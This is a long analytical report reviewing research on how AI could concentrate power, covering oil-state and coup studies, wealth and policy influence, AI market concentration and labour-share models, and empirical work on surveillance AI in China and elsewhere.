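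A better explanation is that Norway was already a democracy. Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil makes autocracies less likely to become democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies. In *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, Brooks and Kurtz describe the work of other researchers, who think that oil stabilises whatever regime is in place. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found signs of a resource curse when they didn't control for earlier institutions that promote democracy. Some of the weak institutions blamed on oil may therefore have existed before it.

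Poorer democracies give mixed support to this explanation. Smith and Waldner note that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, but the country later became an autocracy while still dependent on oil. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that oil has not transformed politics in Guyana, a small democracy with an oil boom, in the way the resource curse would predict. The boom is too recent to settle the question.

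A country that already has strong elections and courts when AI revenue arrives is therefore more likely to keep them than an autocracy is to acquire them. But AI might end most paid work, which oil did not do in any of these democracies.

Oil also never replaced soldiers. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but found no evidence that they had more soldiers. Andersen and colleagues argue that rulers use oil money to buy the loyalty of the soldiers they have. AI could replace those soldiers, so the oil studies could underestimate the danger of AI controlled by a state. They could also overestimate the danger where private companies own the AI and the state receives only taxes, since that arrangement is closer to the oil industry before the 1970s.

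### The influence of the rich on American policy

Wealth can also affect a democracy without ending it, if politicians follow the wishes of the rich. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. They estimated the views of people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, then checked whether the government made each change within four years.

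The views of affluent and middle-income people each predicted policy when analyzed separately. When Gilens and Page analyzed them together, along with the positions of interest groups, the views of the affluent still had a strong effect and those of middle-income people had almost none. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

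Critics replied that the two groups mostly wanted the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Views this similar also make it hard for a statistical model to separate the two groups' influence, so the near-zero figure for the middle is less certain than it looks.

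Gilens and Page answered that agreement is different from influence, because a group can get the policy it wants without having caused it. Their critics' count also ignores the size of each majority. If 90% of affluent people and 51% of middle-income people favour a tax cut, the count treats the two groups as agreeing, even though support is much broader among the affluent.

The 53% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rich simply rule America. But neither side measured the influence of the people who might own advanced AI. The 90th percentile of household income was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, a level that many doctors and senior engineers reach. Page, Bartels and Seawright (2013) interviewed a much richer group of 83 people in the Chicago area for *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*. Only 19% of them thought the government should make sure that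 everyone who wants a job can find one, compared with 68% of the public. The sample is small and local, but the disagreement is about a kind of policy that mass unemployment would make urgent.

Middle-income Americans have often got the policies they wanted partly because richer people wanted them too. AI could reduce this agreement. If some people live on shares in data centres and others on public payments, they will probably disagree more about taxes and benefits than a doctor and a bus driver do today.

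The evidence is also mixed for the claim that inequality makes elites resist democracy. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined countries' moves to and from democracy between 1980 and 2000. Conflict between rich and poor played a part in just over half of the moves to democracy, and many of these happened in very unequal countries, where Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts repression. Such conflict drove fewer than a third of the moves away from democracy. Rich people's fear of taxes is therefore only one reason democracies fall, and the soldiers or politicians who overthrow them often have their own motives.

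### Who has to cooperate in a coup

Powell and Thyne's *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) counted 457 attempted coups, about half of which succeeded. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) found that insiders such as officers and ministers removed about two-thirds of 303 autocratic leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

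These figures probably understate the public's importance, because officers may turn on a ruler after seeing crowds in the street. Even so, an autocrat who used AI to replace his generals would remove a more common threat than one who used it to replace factory workers.

A coup needs few active supporters. *Seizing Power* (Singh 2014) describes it as a coordination problem. Most officers care more about being on the winning side and avoiding a civil war than about which side wins, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters who seize a radio station and announce that they have already won can make the claim come true, because officers who believe it stop resisting. Senior officers have an advantage because they can call meetings and give orders. In Singh's data, about two-thirds of attempts led by the top ranks succeeded, compared with less than a third of those led by the lowest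 ranks.

The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 shows how expectations can defeat plotters who command plenty of force. Its leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. But they failed to control the news, and state television showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, defying them from the top of a tank. Army units hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days.

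A person with secure command of enough drones wouldn't need to convince hundreds of officers that he had already won, because the drones would follow his orders regardless of what other drones did. But if several people had partial access to the command system, they would have to guess one another's intentions, much as officers do now.

Rulers have long tried to make coups harder. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, described how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second army to balance the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched one another. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'État*, tested the second-army method statistically and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where a ruler had armed forces outside the regular military's command. But such forces did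 not deter attempts in general, and creating a new one made an attempt more likely in the following year, probably because regular officers resented losing money and status.

A presidential guard can also turn on the president. In 2023, guard commanders in Niger and Gabon overthrew their presidents. Gabon had been a major oil producer since at least 1960, so decades of oil revenue had not guaranteed its president the loyalty of his guard commander.

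AI could take over some coup-proofing, for example by searching officers' messages for signs of a plot. Coup-proofing can weaken an army, because a commander chosen for being the president's cousin may be a poor soldier, and rival units may refuse to help each other in a war. AI might spare rulers this trade-off, since software could be both obedient and competent. But whoever maintained the software could turn it against the ruler, as the guard commanders in Niger and Gabon did with their troops. A ruler might respond by buying separate systems and using each to monitor the others.

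### National income and the survival of democracy

*What Makes Democracies Endure?* (Przeworski, Alvarez and colleagues, 1996) studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that democracies survive much longer in rich countries. A democracy with an income below $1,000 per person, in 1985 dollars, was expected to last about 8 years. The figure rose to 33 years for incomes between $2,000 and $4,000, and to about 100 years between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy in the study fell at an income above $6,055, Argentina's level shortly before its army took power in 1976.

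Later cases have broken this rule. The Thai army overthrew elected governments in 2006 and 2014, when Thailand was richer than Argentina had been. Hungary was richer still when V-Dem stopped counting it as a democracy in the late 2010s. Its elected government had weakened the courts and the press without the army's involvement. The United States is much richer than either country, and it lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, although V-Dem still counts it as a democracy.

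Military coups nevertheless remain very rare in rich democracies. One common explanation is that politicians who lose an election there can still earn a good living and run again in a few years, so they have little reason to risk a war. But if the next government might use AI to stay in power permanently, the losers would have a reason to fight now, however rich the country is.

AI could also raise national income without the social changes that usually accompany it. Two countries can have the same income per person even if one earns it through millions of skilled workers and the other through one industry with few employees. Ross points out that Przeworski and his co-authors left six oil-rich states on the Arabian Peninsula out of their data. None of them was a democracy, so leaving them out could not have affected the figures on how long democracies last. But those figures come from countries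 where ordinary people did most of the work, so we can't tell from them whether a democracy would be equally safe if its wealth came from machines.

### The relative strength of the two channels

In these studies, control of the state affects who can remove whom from power more than wealth does. A successful coup changes the government within days. Oil measurably hindered democracy only after governments had taken it over from companies, and even then a typical increase in oil wealth lowered a country's democracy score by fewer than 5 points out of 100. When affluent and middle-income people in the United States disagreed, the affluent had at most a moderate advantage, and voters could still dismiss the politicians who had sided with them.

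The comparison is uneven, however, because a coup has a date and an obvious winner, while a company that quietly keeps a tax proposal off the agenda leaves no event to count. None of these studies covers fortunes on the scale that AI might create, and the case for state power also relies on evidence from rulers who had to keep human soldiers on their side.

The danger also depends on a country's political system. In an autocracy, AI could help protect the ruler from the insiders who have most often removed such leaders, and no election would replace that check. In a rich democracy, the record gives more reason to worry about an elected government dismantling the courts than about a military coup. Wealthy backers could help such a government by paying for its campaigns or buying newspapers that criticise it. The history of oil also lends some support to the worry that nationalising AI companies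 would only shift the danger from their owners to the state.

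## Measurements of wealth and market power in the AI economy

How much power people can gain economically from AI depends on how few of them control it and the resources needed to build it, and on how much income moves from workers to owners. Economists have measured both, but the income figures lag several years behind the technology.

### Why size lowers costs

Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that developers of AI models have high fixed costs and low running costs. Training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, for example, took about $130 million of computing. Adapting a trained model to particular uses costs less, and each answer it gives costs very little.

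Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $1 billion to train and $10 a year per user to run. A company with 10 million users has an average cost of $110 per user, and a company with 100 million users has an average cost of $20. The larger company can charge $30 and make a profit, while the smaller one would lose $80 per user at that price.

A single model can check computer code, plan a holiday and edit a letter, so a company that has paid for training can enter many markets cheaply. Large technology companies also own data that others can't get, and their computing power helps them attract engineers. Korinek and Vipra think these advantages may reduce the number of companies in the market over time. Spending on computing for the leading models roughly tripled each year for 15 years, which made it more expensive for new companies to enter.

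### Rivalry among developers

So far, the number of strong developers has grown. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had beaten the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' votes. Several of them had released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users preferred the top-ranked model's answer to the second-ranked model's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer could catch up if it had a very large budget.

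The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models for work such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. It also reports that the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a developer usually keeps such a position for only a few months.

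These low prices may not last. Korinek and Vipra describe the market in 2024 as close to Bertrand competition, in which companies with nearly identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. In the example above, that price is $10 per user, which leaves nothing to pay for training. Developers can keep charging so little only while someone covers their losses, and a company with a separate, profitable business can sustain those losses longer.

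Many of the investors covering those losses are large technology companies. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon in Anthropic, so counting developers overstates the number of independent owners. The OECD also warns that developers could offer their most capable models only to selected partners. Cheap access to older models would do little to help other firms compete with those partners.

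### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the markets that AI depends on, from finished models back to refined minerals. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), with which competition authorities assess mergers. It is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four companies with 25% of the market each give an index of 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. American agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

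| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (top company) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | about 57% (top company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
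| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Concentration is low among the models and clouds that customers use and much higher among suppliers of chips and minerals. The last two rows give countries' shares, and a country may contain several competing firms. For the other layers, the index slightly understates concentration because Akimitsu leaves out the squared market shares of small suppliers that his sources don't list separately.

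The figure for AI models is the least reliable. It comes from a single day in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. People who use it can switch models easily, so they are probably less loyal than people who open ChatGPT directly. Measuring spending instead of use gives a very different result. At the end of 2023, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra's paper, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone give an index of about 2,470. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two companies as one raises the index to about 4,800. The market has become more competitive since then, but OpenRouter's figures probably exaggerate the change.

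When Akimitsu groups the developers of leading models by country, the index rises from about 2,980 in 2023 to about 5,540 in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Customers can choose among many companies, but the American or Chinese government regulates nearly all of those companies at home.

It is harder to say who gains power from the bottlenecks further up the supply chain. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and China refines most of the minerals. Each can stop the others from producing, but none can build an AI system alone. Governments can use these bottlenecks more freely than company owners can, because a company loses its income if it refuses to sell, while a government can ban exports for political reasons. China, for example, required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and the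 price outside China rose sharply.

The main threat was a shortage of gallium rather than its higher price. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise the cost of the chip by only 0.1%, but a factory with no gallium couldn't make the chip at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's economic power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has, since chips could do the work of a large skilled population. About 92% of the most advanced chip production is in Taiwan.

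Other countries could reduce some of this dependence. China has only 32% of the world's graphite reserves, and Western refineries already process ores that contain gallium, though they don't recover it. But new refineries take years to build, so these bottlenecks matter most in a sudden conflict.

### Wages when computers can do all work

If AI replaced human labour in general, most income could go to owners even if the industry were competitive. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo, a Yale economist, sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

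He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live performance is probably supplementary. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, because the fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. People can still work alongside them, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human because computing power has better uses.

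In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker's wage equals the output of the computing power needed to replace her. If replacing an accountant takes 1,000 units of computing a year and each unit produces $80, she earns $80,000 a year. An employer would use computers rather than pay her more, and if one employer offered less, another would outbid it.

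The labour share is then H/(Q + H). Suppose that H stays at 100 while computing power grows:

| Computing power (Q) | Human work in the same units (H) | Labour share | Total wages, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 900 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% | 100% |

Restrepo argues that workers' share of income would almost disappear, but that their total wages would be no lower than before AI. A group of workers, he reasons, could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive economy, their work outside the zone must therefore be worth at least as much as it would be inside, because otherwise moving them there would raise output.

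One limit of this argument is that people in the zone would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources. The argument also concerns total wages, so some workers could still lose a lot. Companies automate gradually if computing power is scarce, which gives people time to change jobs. But if computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, a profession's pay can drop overnight when software becomes able to do the last task that only its members could do.

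In this model, the labour share also equals the fraction of output that would be lost if everyone stopped working. A general strike would reduce output by half in the first row of the table but by only a thousandth in the last, even though the strikers earn the same wages. Today a general strike would reduce output by far more than labour's share of income, because most machines need people to run them. Restrepo says that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in his model nobody would miss us. Workers could therefore keep their living standards and still lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to refuse work.

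The world is far from the situation in the last row. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹ operations per second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By that crude comparison, the computers are equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But software may need much less computing than a brain for the same task, so the comparison is a poor guide to when machines could replace most workers.

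### The labour share and the ownership of capital

The labour share in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). Generative AI can't have caused this fall, because ChatGPT appeared only in 2022. Economists have proposed other explanations, including earlier automation, globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of dominant companies.

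Even today, pay can rise while the labour share falls, because the average hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If automation raises output from $100 to $130 an hour while the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, the wage rises from $60 to $65. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall would raise average wages in all 12 rich countries they studied. These estimates are rough, because their equation explains less than a quarter of the variation in the American data.

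They also assume competitive markets. If the labour share falls because a few companies use their market power to charge more, wages fall too, with no gain in output to make up for it. The same drop in the labour share could come from better machines or from weaker competition between companies, which is one reason the concentration figures matter even to people who will never buy an AI model.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that language models could affect at least half the tasks of up to 49% of workers, once companies have made the necessary complementary investments. Many of those workers could keep their jobs and simply work faster. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell relative to that of more experienced workers. The gap is consistent with companies hiring fewer beginners,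 but other changes in those occupations could contribute to it.

The economist Paul Krugman thinks the AI boom could hurt workers even if the software replaces few of them. Money that goes into data centres doesn't go into housing or factories, which employ many more people for each dollar invested. He expects this to slow wage growth but probably not to cause mass unemployment. If he is right, part of the effect could fade when the building boom ends.

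How far a lower labour share increases inequality depends on who owns capital. Suppose that in a hypothetical economy the richest tenth of people receive 30% of wages and 80% of income from capital. If the labour share falls from 60% to 40%, the richest tenth's share of all income rises from 50% to 60%, and everyone else's falls from 50% to 40%. Everyone else's income still rises if total output grows by more than a quarter, but they have a smaller share of the total income that could be spent on lobbying, newspapers or campaigns.

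If everyone owned the same amount of capital, the same fall in the labour share would make incomes more equal. The richest tenth would still receive 30% of wages but only 10% of income from capital, so their share of total income would fall from 22% to 18%. Autor and Kausik note that ownership is in fact highly uneven and warn that concentrated wealth could endanger democratic governments. Krugman argues that a falling labour share speeds up the move towards oligarchy because a small group owns so much of the capital.

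### An AI company compared with the world economy

OpenAI is one of the largest companies whose main business is AI models. If its revenue were $70 billion a year, a figure used here for illustration, that would be about 0.055% of a world output of $128 trillion. To reach 1%, OpenAI would need revenue of $1.28 trillion, about 18 times as much and nearly twice Amazon's 2025 revenue.

How long this would take depends heavily on how fast OpenAI's revenue grows. Assuming world output grows by 5% a year in money terms, OpenAI would get there in about four and a half years if its revenue doubled every year, about eight years if it grew by 50% a year, and about 22 years if it grew by 20%.

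Extrapolating current trends is unsafe because every successful new industry grows much faster than the economy at first, and none can do so forever. The market that Korinek and Vipra study went from one company with a clear lead to many close rivals within 14 months. Training costs are also hard to extrapolate. Gemini Ultra cost $130 million to train, and if costs kept growing about threefold a year, training one model would cost more than $1 trillion after eight years. Investors might pay that if AI were transforming the economy, but they would have no reason to if its benefits were small. Forecasts of those benefits differ widely. Korinek and Vipra cite banks and consultancies that expect generative AI to support 7 to 10% of world output within a decade, and an estimate by Acemoglu that it will add only 0.07% a year to growth.

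The AI economy looks larger when measured by investment than by revenue. The OECD cites a forecast that the five largest American technology companies will spend $660 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure is about 0.5% of world output, although not all of the spending is for AI. These companies decide where to build data centres and who can rent them, whether or not the investment makes a profit.

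Revenue is also a poor measure of power because it depends on price. Meta gave its Llama models away, so they earned almost nothing directly, no matter how many companies relied on them. Gallium sellers earn very little compared with the chip industry, even though they could shut it down.

### Economic remedies

Governments could try to keep the market open through competition policy. The OECD recommends helping smaller companies get computing power and data, making systems work with one another, and examining partnerships that could lock out rivals. Intervening early may hold back innovation, but waiting may leave a few companies too entrenched to dislodge. Akimitsu points out that merger law is also of little use further up the supply chain, because no authority can create a second ASML or regulate a refinery in another country.

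Competition policy wouldn't protect workers' share of income from automation. The markets in Restrepo's model are fully competitive, and that share still falls to almost nothing. More competition would divide the income from capital among more companies, but people who own no capital would get none of it.

Taxing income from AI would reach those people, and the rate needn't be very high. In the second row of Restrepo's table, where computing earns nine times as much as workers do, an 11% tax on computing income would raise about as much as all wages combined. A public wealth fund would instead make citizens part-owners of the companies, much as Norway's fund invests the country's oil profits in shares.

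Restrepo also suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. One version would give every citizen a right to some computing capacity, which they could use themselves or rent to a company. In his model, a right to a fixed number of units would, like a wage, hold its value but shrink relative to the economy, while a right to a fixed percentage of all computing power would grow with the economy.

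All these remedies require the state to remain accountable. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that elites who no longer need workers would have no incentive to support a universal basic income. He also expects governments to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules in order to compete with other countries, and later to bring them into the security state. Officials would then be partners of the companies they are supposed to tax or break up.

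Carvalho also describes how an AI company could gain leverage by threatening to cut off a whole country from systems that its hospitals and banks rely on. The cutoff would be like a national strike, but by the company instead of by workers, who would have lost that power. A democratic government might hesitate to tax such a company, but voters could still replace that government with one willing to try. An autocratic government might find it easier to take over the company's data centres, and could then give computing power to loyal citizens and withhold it from critics.

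## Studies of AI systems that governments already use to watch and police people

Governments have used AI to watch their citizens for more than a decade, so researchers can study some of its political effects directly rather than inferring them from oil states or coups. Much of this research is about facial recognition, software that compares a face on camera with stored photographs. The best evidence on whether the technology helps a government stay in control comes from China, where the Ministry of Finance keeps a database of what public agencies buy.

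### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined that database with news reports of unrest. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Among nearly three million public contracts from 2013 to 2019, they found 28,023 that police and other security agencies awarded to facial recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

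They then followed each prefecture, the level of government below a province, from quarter to quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else could still explain both the unrest and the purchases. For example, a building boom might cause land disputes and also give the local government more money for police equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, since a storm can affect whether people gather in the street but has no obvious effect on whether the police buy software. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with one another and with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day. Unrest that the weather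 helped to predict also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The method splits the data at random, and the estimate depends on the split. In a footnote, Beraja and colleagues report a median estimate of 0.24 over 100 random splits. Weather alone also predicted unrest poorly, and was useful only when combined with unrest elsewhere.

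It is harder to find out whether facial recognition reduces unrest. Prefectures with a lot of it may have more protests than others simply because their police expected trouble and bought it for that reason. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more AI. Leaving out the adjustments for place and time, their equation is

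Unrest = β₁AI + β₂Weather + β₃(Weather × AI)

AI is the amount of facial recognition that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and Weather is the amount of unrest expected from the weather. All three variables, including Unrest, are measured in standard deviations from the average. β₂ is the effect of the weather in a prefecture with an average amount of AI, and β₃ is the change in that effect for each extra standard deviation of AI. The estimates were 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃, so weather that raised unrest by 0.92 where the police had an average amount of AI raised it by 0.69, a quarter less, where they had one standard deviation more. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

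The estimate of β₃ is not very precise. It falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the simplest version, but passes it when Beraja and colleagues adjust for population.

Beraja and colleagues found no clear sign that AI bought by agencies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, went with fewer protests. We would expect that pattern if well-run prefectures buy new technology and have fewer protests for unrelated reasons, so the finding makes good local management a less likely explanation. But police who buy facial recognition may also try to prevent protests in other ways that don't appear in purchase records.

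Fewer protests could mean that people stayed at home because a camera might identify them, or that the police had already detained the organisers, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Censorship could also hide some events, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI now supplies part of the state's ability to control unrest, but they do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this added ability would make repression more attractive than concessions.

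### The suppliers' gains

The same purchases helped the companies that sold the software. After winning a first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these extra products were for commercial customers such as shops.

Police contracts give a company money and access to data that its rivals can't collect, such as video from street cameras. The company can train its software on this data and use what it learns in products for other buyers. To check that security contracts matter more than other government contracts, Beraja and colleagues compared the two types in places with similar levels of unrest. Companies with security contracts released about ten more products over two years than the others. With adjustments for the size of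 the company and the contract, the gap fell to four products and was no longer statistically significant. Those adjustments may remove part of the effect being measured, since large contracts are one way the police help suppliers.

Security contracts also roughly tripled a company's chance of starting to export, though exporting remained rare. Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer, and some released more commercial software too.

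This connects the political and economic channels. A government uses its political power to give a company money and data, the company becomes more competitive, and the government can then buy better tools of control. Many economists have expected autocracies to fall behind in technology because inventors fear that the ruler will take what they build. In facial recognition, however, the ruler's fear of protest created demand for companies' products.

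The company doesn't gain much power over the state in this exchange. The police decide who gets the data and the next contract, so a supplier can become richer while depending more on the police. Its owners might have more leverage if the police relied on a single company, but these records list 7,837 facial recognition companies in China, about 1,100 of which had won at least one public security contract.

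Democratic governments also create successful industries through their purchases, as the American military did when it funded the research behind the internet. The study covers only one kind of AI and counts products without measuring their quality. If engineers moved into facial recognition from medical AI, for example, the overall gain for Chinese technology would be smaller than it looks.

### Fewer public services

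Police surveillance can also affect people who never protest. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied the Golden Shield Project, a national programme of police databases and networks that China began building around 2000. Counties received these systems at different times, so Xu compared how local governments changed after receiving them with how others changed over the same years.

Local governments with digital surveillance arrested more political activists, and they spent more on public security and less on public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't tell who opposes it has to keep nearly everyone reasonably content, but once it can identify its opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

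This is close to what the theories of power-sharing predict, except that total spending on security rose. In those theories, AI makes repression cheaper. But if each arrest becomes easier, a government may make more arrests instead of cutting its police budget, so lower police spending would be a poor sign of whether surveillance is working.

Xu's method assumes that counties with and without the new systems would otherwise have developed similarly. That assumption may be wrong if Beijing gave the systems first to counties where it already planned to be stricter. But his results agree with those of Beraja and colleagues, who studied a later technology with a different method. Both studies come from one closed autocracy with an unusually capable administration. Another government might gain less from the same equipment if it couldn't keep the cameras working or send officers to the right address.

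### International sales of surveillance AI

Some governments buy these tools from abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. China had the most export deals, with 250, and the United States had 215.

The table gives the average number of deals per buying country among the world's 100 largest economies. The two groups come from the Polity project, which scores how democratic countries are, so they don't match V-Dem's four regime types exactly.

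| Seller | Average deals per strong democracy (48 countries) | Average deals per weak democracy or autocracy (52 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies buy more than twice as much surveillance AI as weak democracies and autocracies, partly because they are richer. But after allowing for wealth and distance, and comparing surveillance AI with other advanced products such as robots, weak democracies and autocracies buy slightly more of it than expected. This tendency is much stronger in China's sales. Compared with its pattern for other advanced products, China is 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy. For the United States, the difference is close to zero.

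Unrest affects these purchases as it did those of the Chinese police. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China in years of unrest at home, but strong democracies were not. Imports by the autocracies and weak democracies had not been rising before the unrest, which suggests that the unrest prompted them.

These imports also coincided with less fair elections and other signs of declining institutions. Beraja and colleagues suggest that China may be exporting its surveillance state, but the timing doesn't establish that the technology caused the decline. A president who is already jailing opponents and closing newspapers may also buy cameras, and would have weakened elections without them.

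The data on deals come mainly from news reports and company announcements, so secret sales are missing. American companies may be especially reluctant to publicize sales to dictators, although the results for China were similar when the comparison left out the United States. The price is known for only about 5% of deals, and some of the buyers are private companies. A purchase also doesn't show how the buyer uses the system. A city may buy cameras to manage traffic and use them to watch protesters years later, or it may never use them that way.

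A ruler who wants AI for political control therefore doesn't need a domestic AI industry. But a government that buys from abroad may need the supplier for updates and repairs, which could give a foreign company, or the government behind it, some leverage over a ruler who has become less dependent on his own people.

### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

Purchase records show little about how officials use a system or who can stop them. The preprint *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines both questions for six systems in six countries, using audits, procurement notices, leaked material, journalism and reports by human rights groups.

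They traced each system through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. They then looked for features that support six characteristics of authoritarian rule:

- Coercive capacity is the ability of those in charge to use or threaten force.
- Accountability erosion is the removal or weakening of oversight.
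- Symbolic safeguards are checks that exist but have little effect.
- Information control includes invasive surveillance as well as the manipulation of information.
- Anticipatory repression is action against people before they have done anything.
- Boundary control is the exclusion of particular groups, especially minorities.

| System | Country and regime type in the study | Use | Characteristics found |
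|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence plate readers | United States, liberal democracy | Recording passing cars for police, businesses and neighbourhoods | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Searching crowds for suspects | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Flagging welfare applications for possible fraud | Boundary control |
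| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza as targets | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards, boundary control |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | China, closed autocracy | Combining data on residents of Xinjiang and flagging people to police | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control |
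| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Recognising faces in the Moscow metro | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, information control, anticipatory repression |

V-Dem has since stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy.

Several of these features appeared in both democracies and autocracies, although Sania and colleagues had expected them to differ strongly by regime. One was that the systems combine many databases. Flock's cameras connect to national police databases, some of which are out of date, and Sfera uses passport records. Another was gaps in the law. A 2022 Russian law exempts the police and intelligence services from its limits on biometric data, while British police use facial recognition under scattered recommendations that leave much to the discretion of the officers in the van.

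The table still shows some differences between regimes. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, points out that information control and anticipatory repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, and symbolic safeguards in the American and Israeli ones. Moscow authorities introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro. Police then used it to find people who had protested before, and arrested some of them ahead of public holidays, before any protest had begun. In 2022, human rights monitors counted 141 people whom police had used Sfera to detain for taking part in protests. In Xinjiang, officials fed the IJOP medical, electricity and location data, mostly about Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. Simple rules, such as flagging an unauthorised preacher, then helped determine who was detained.

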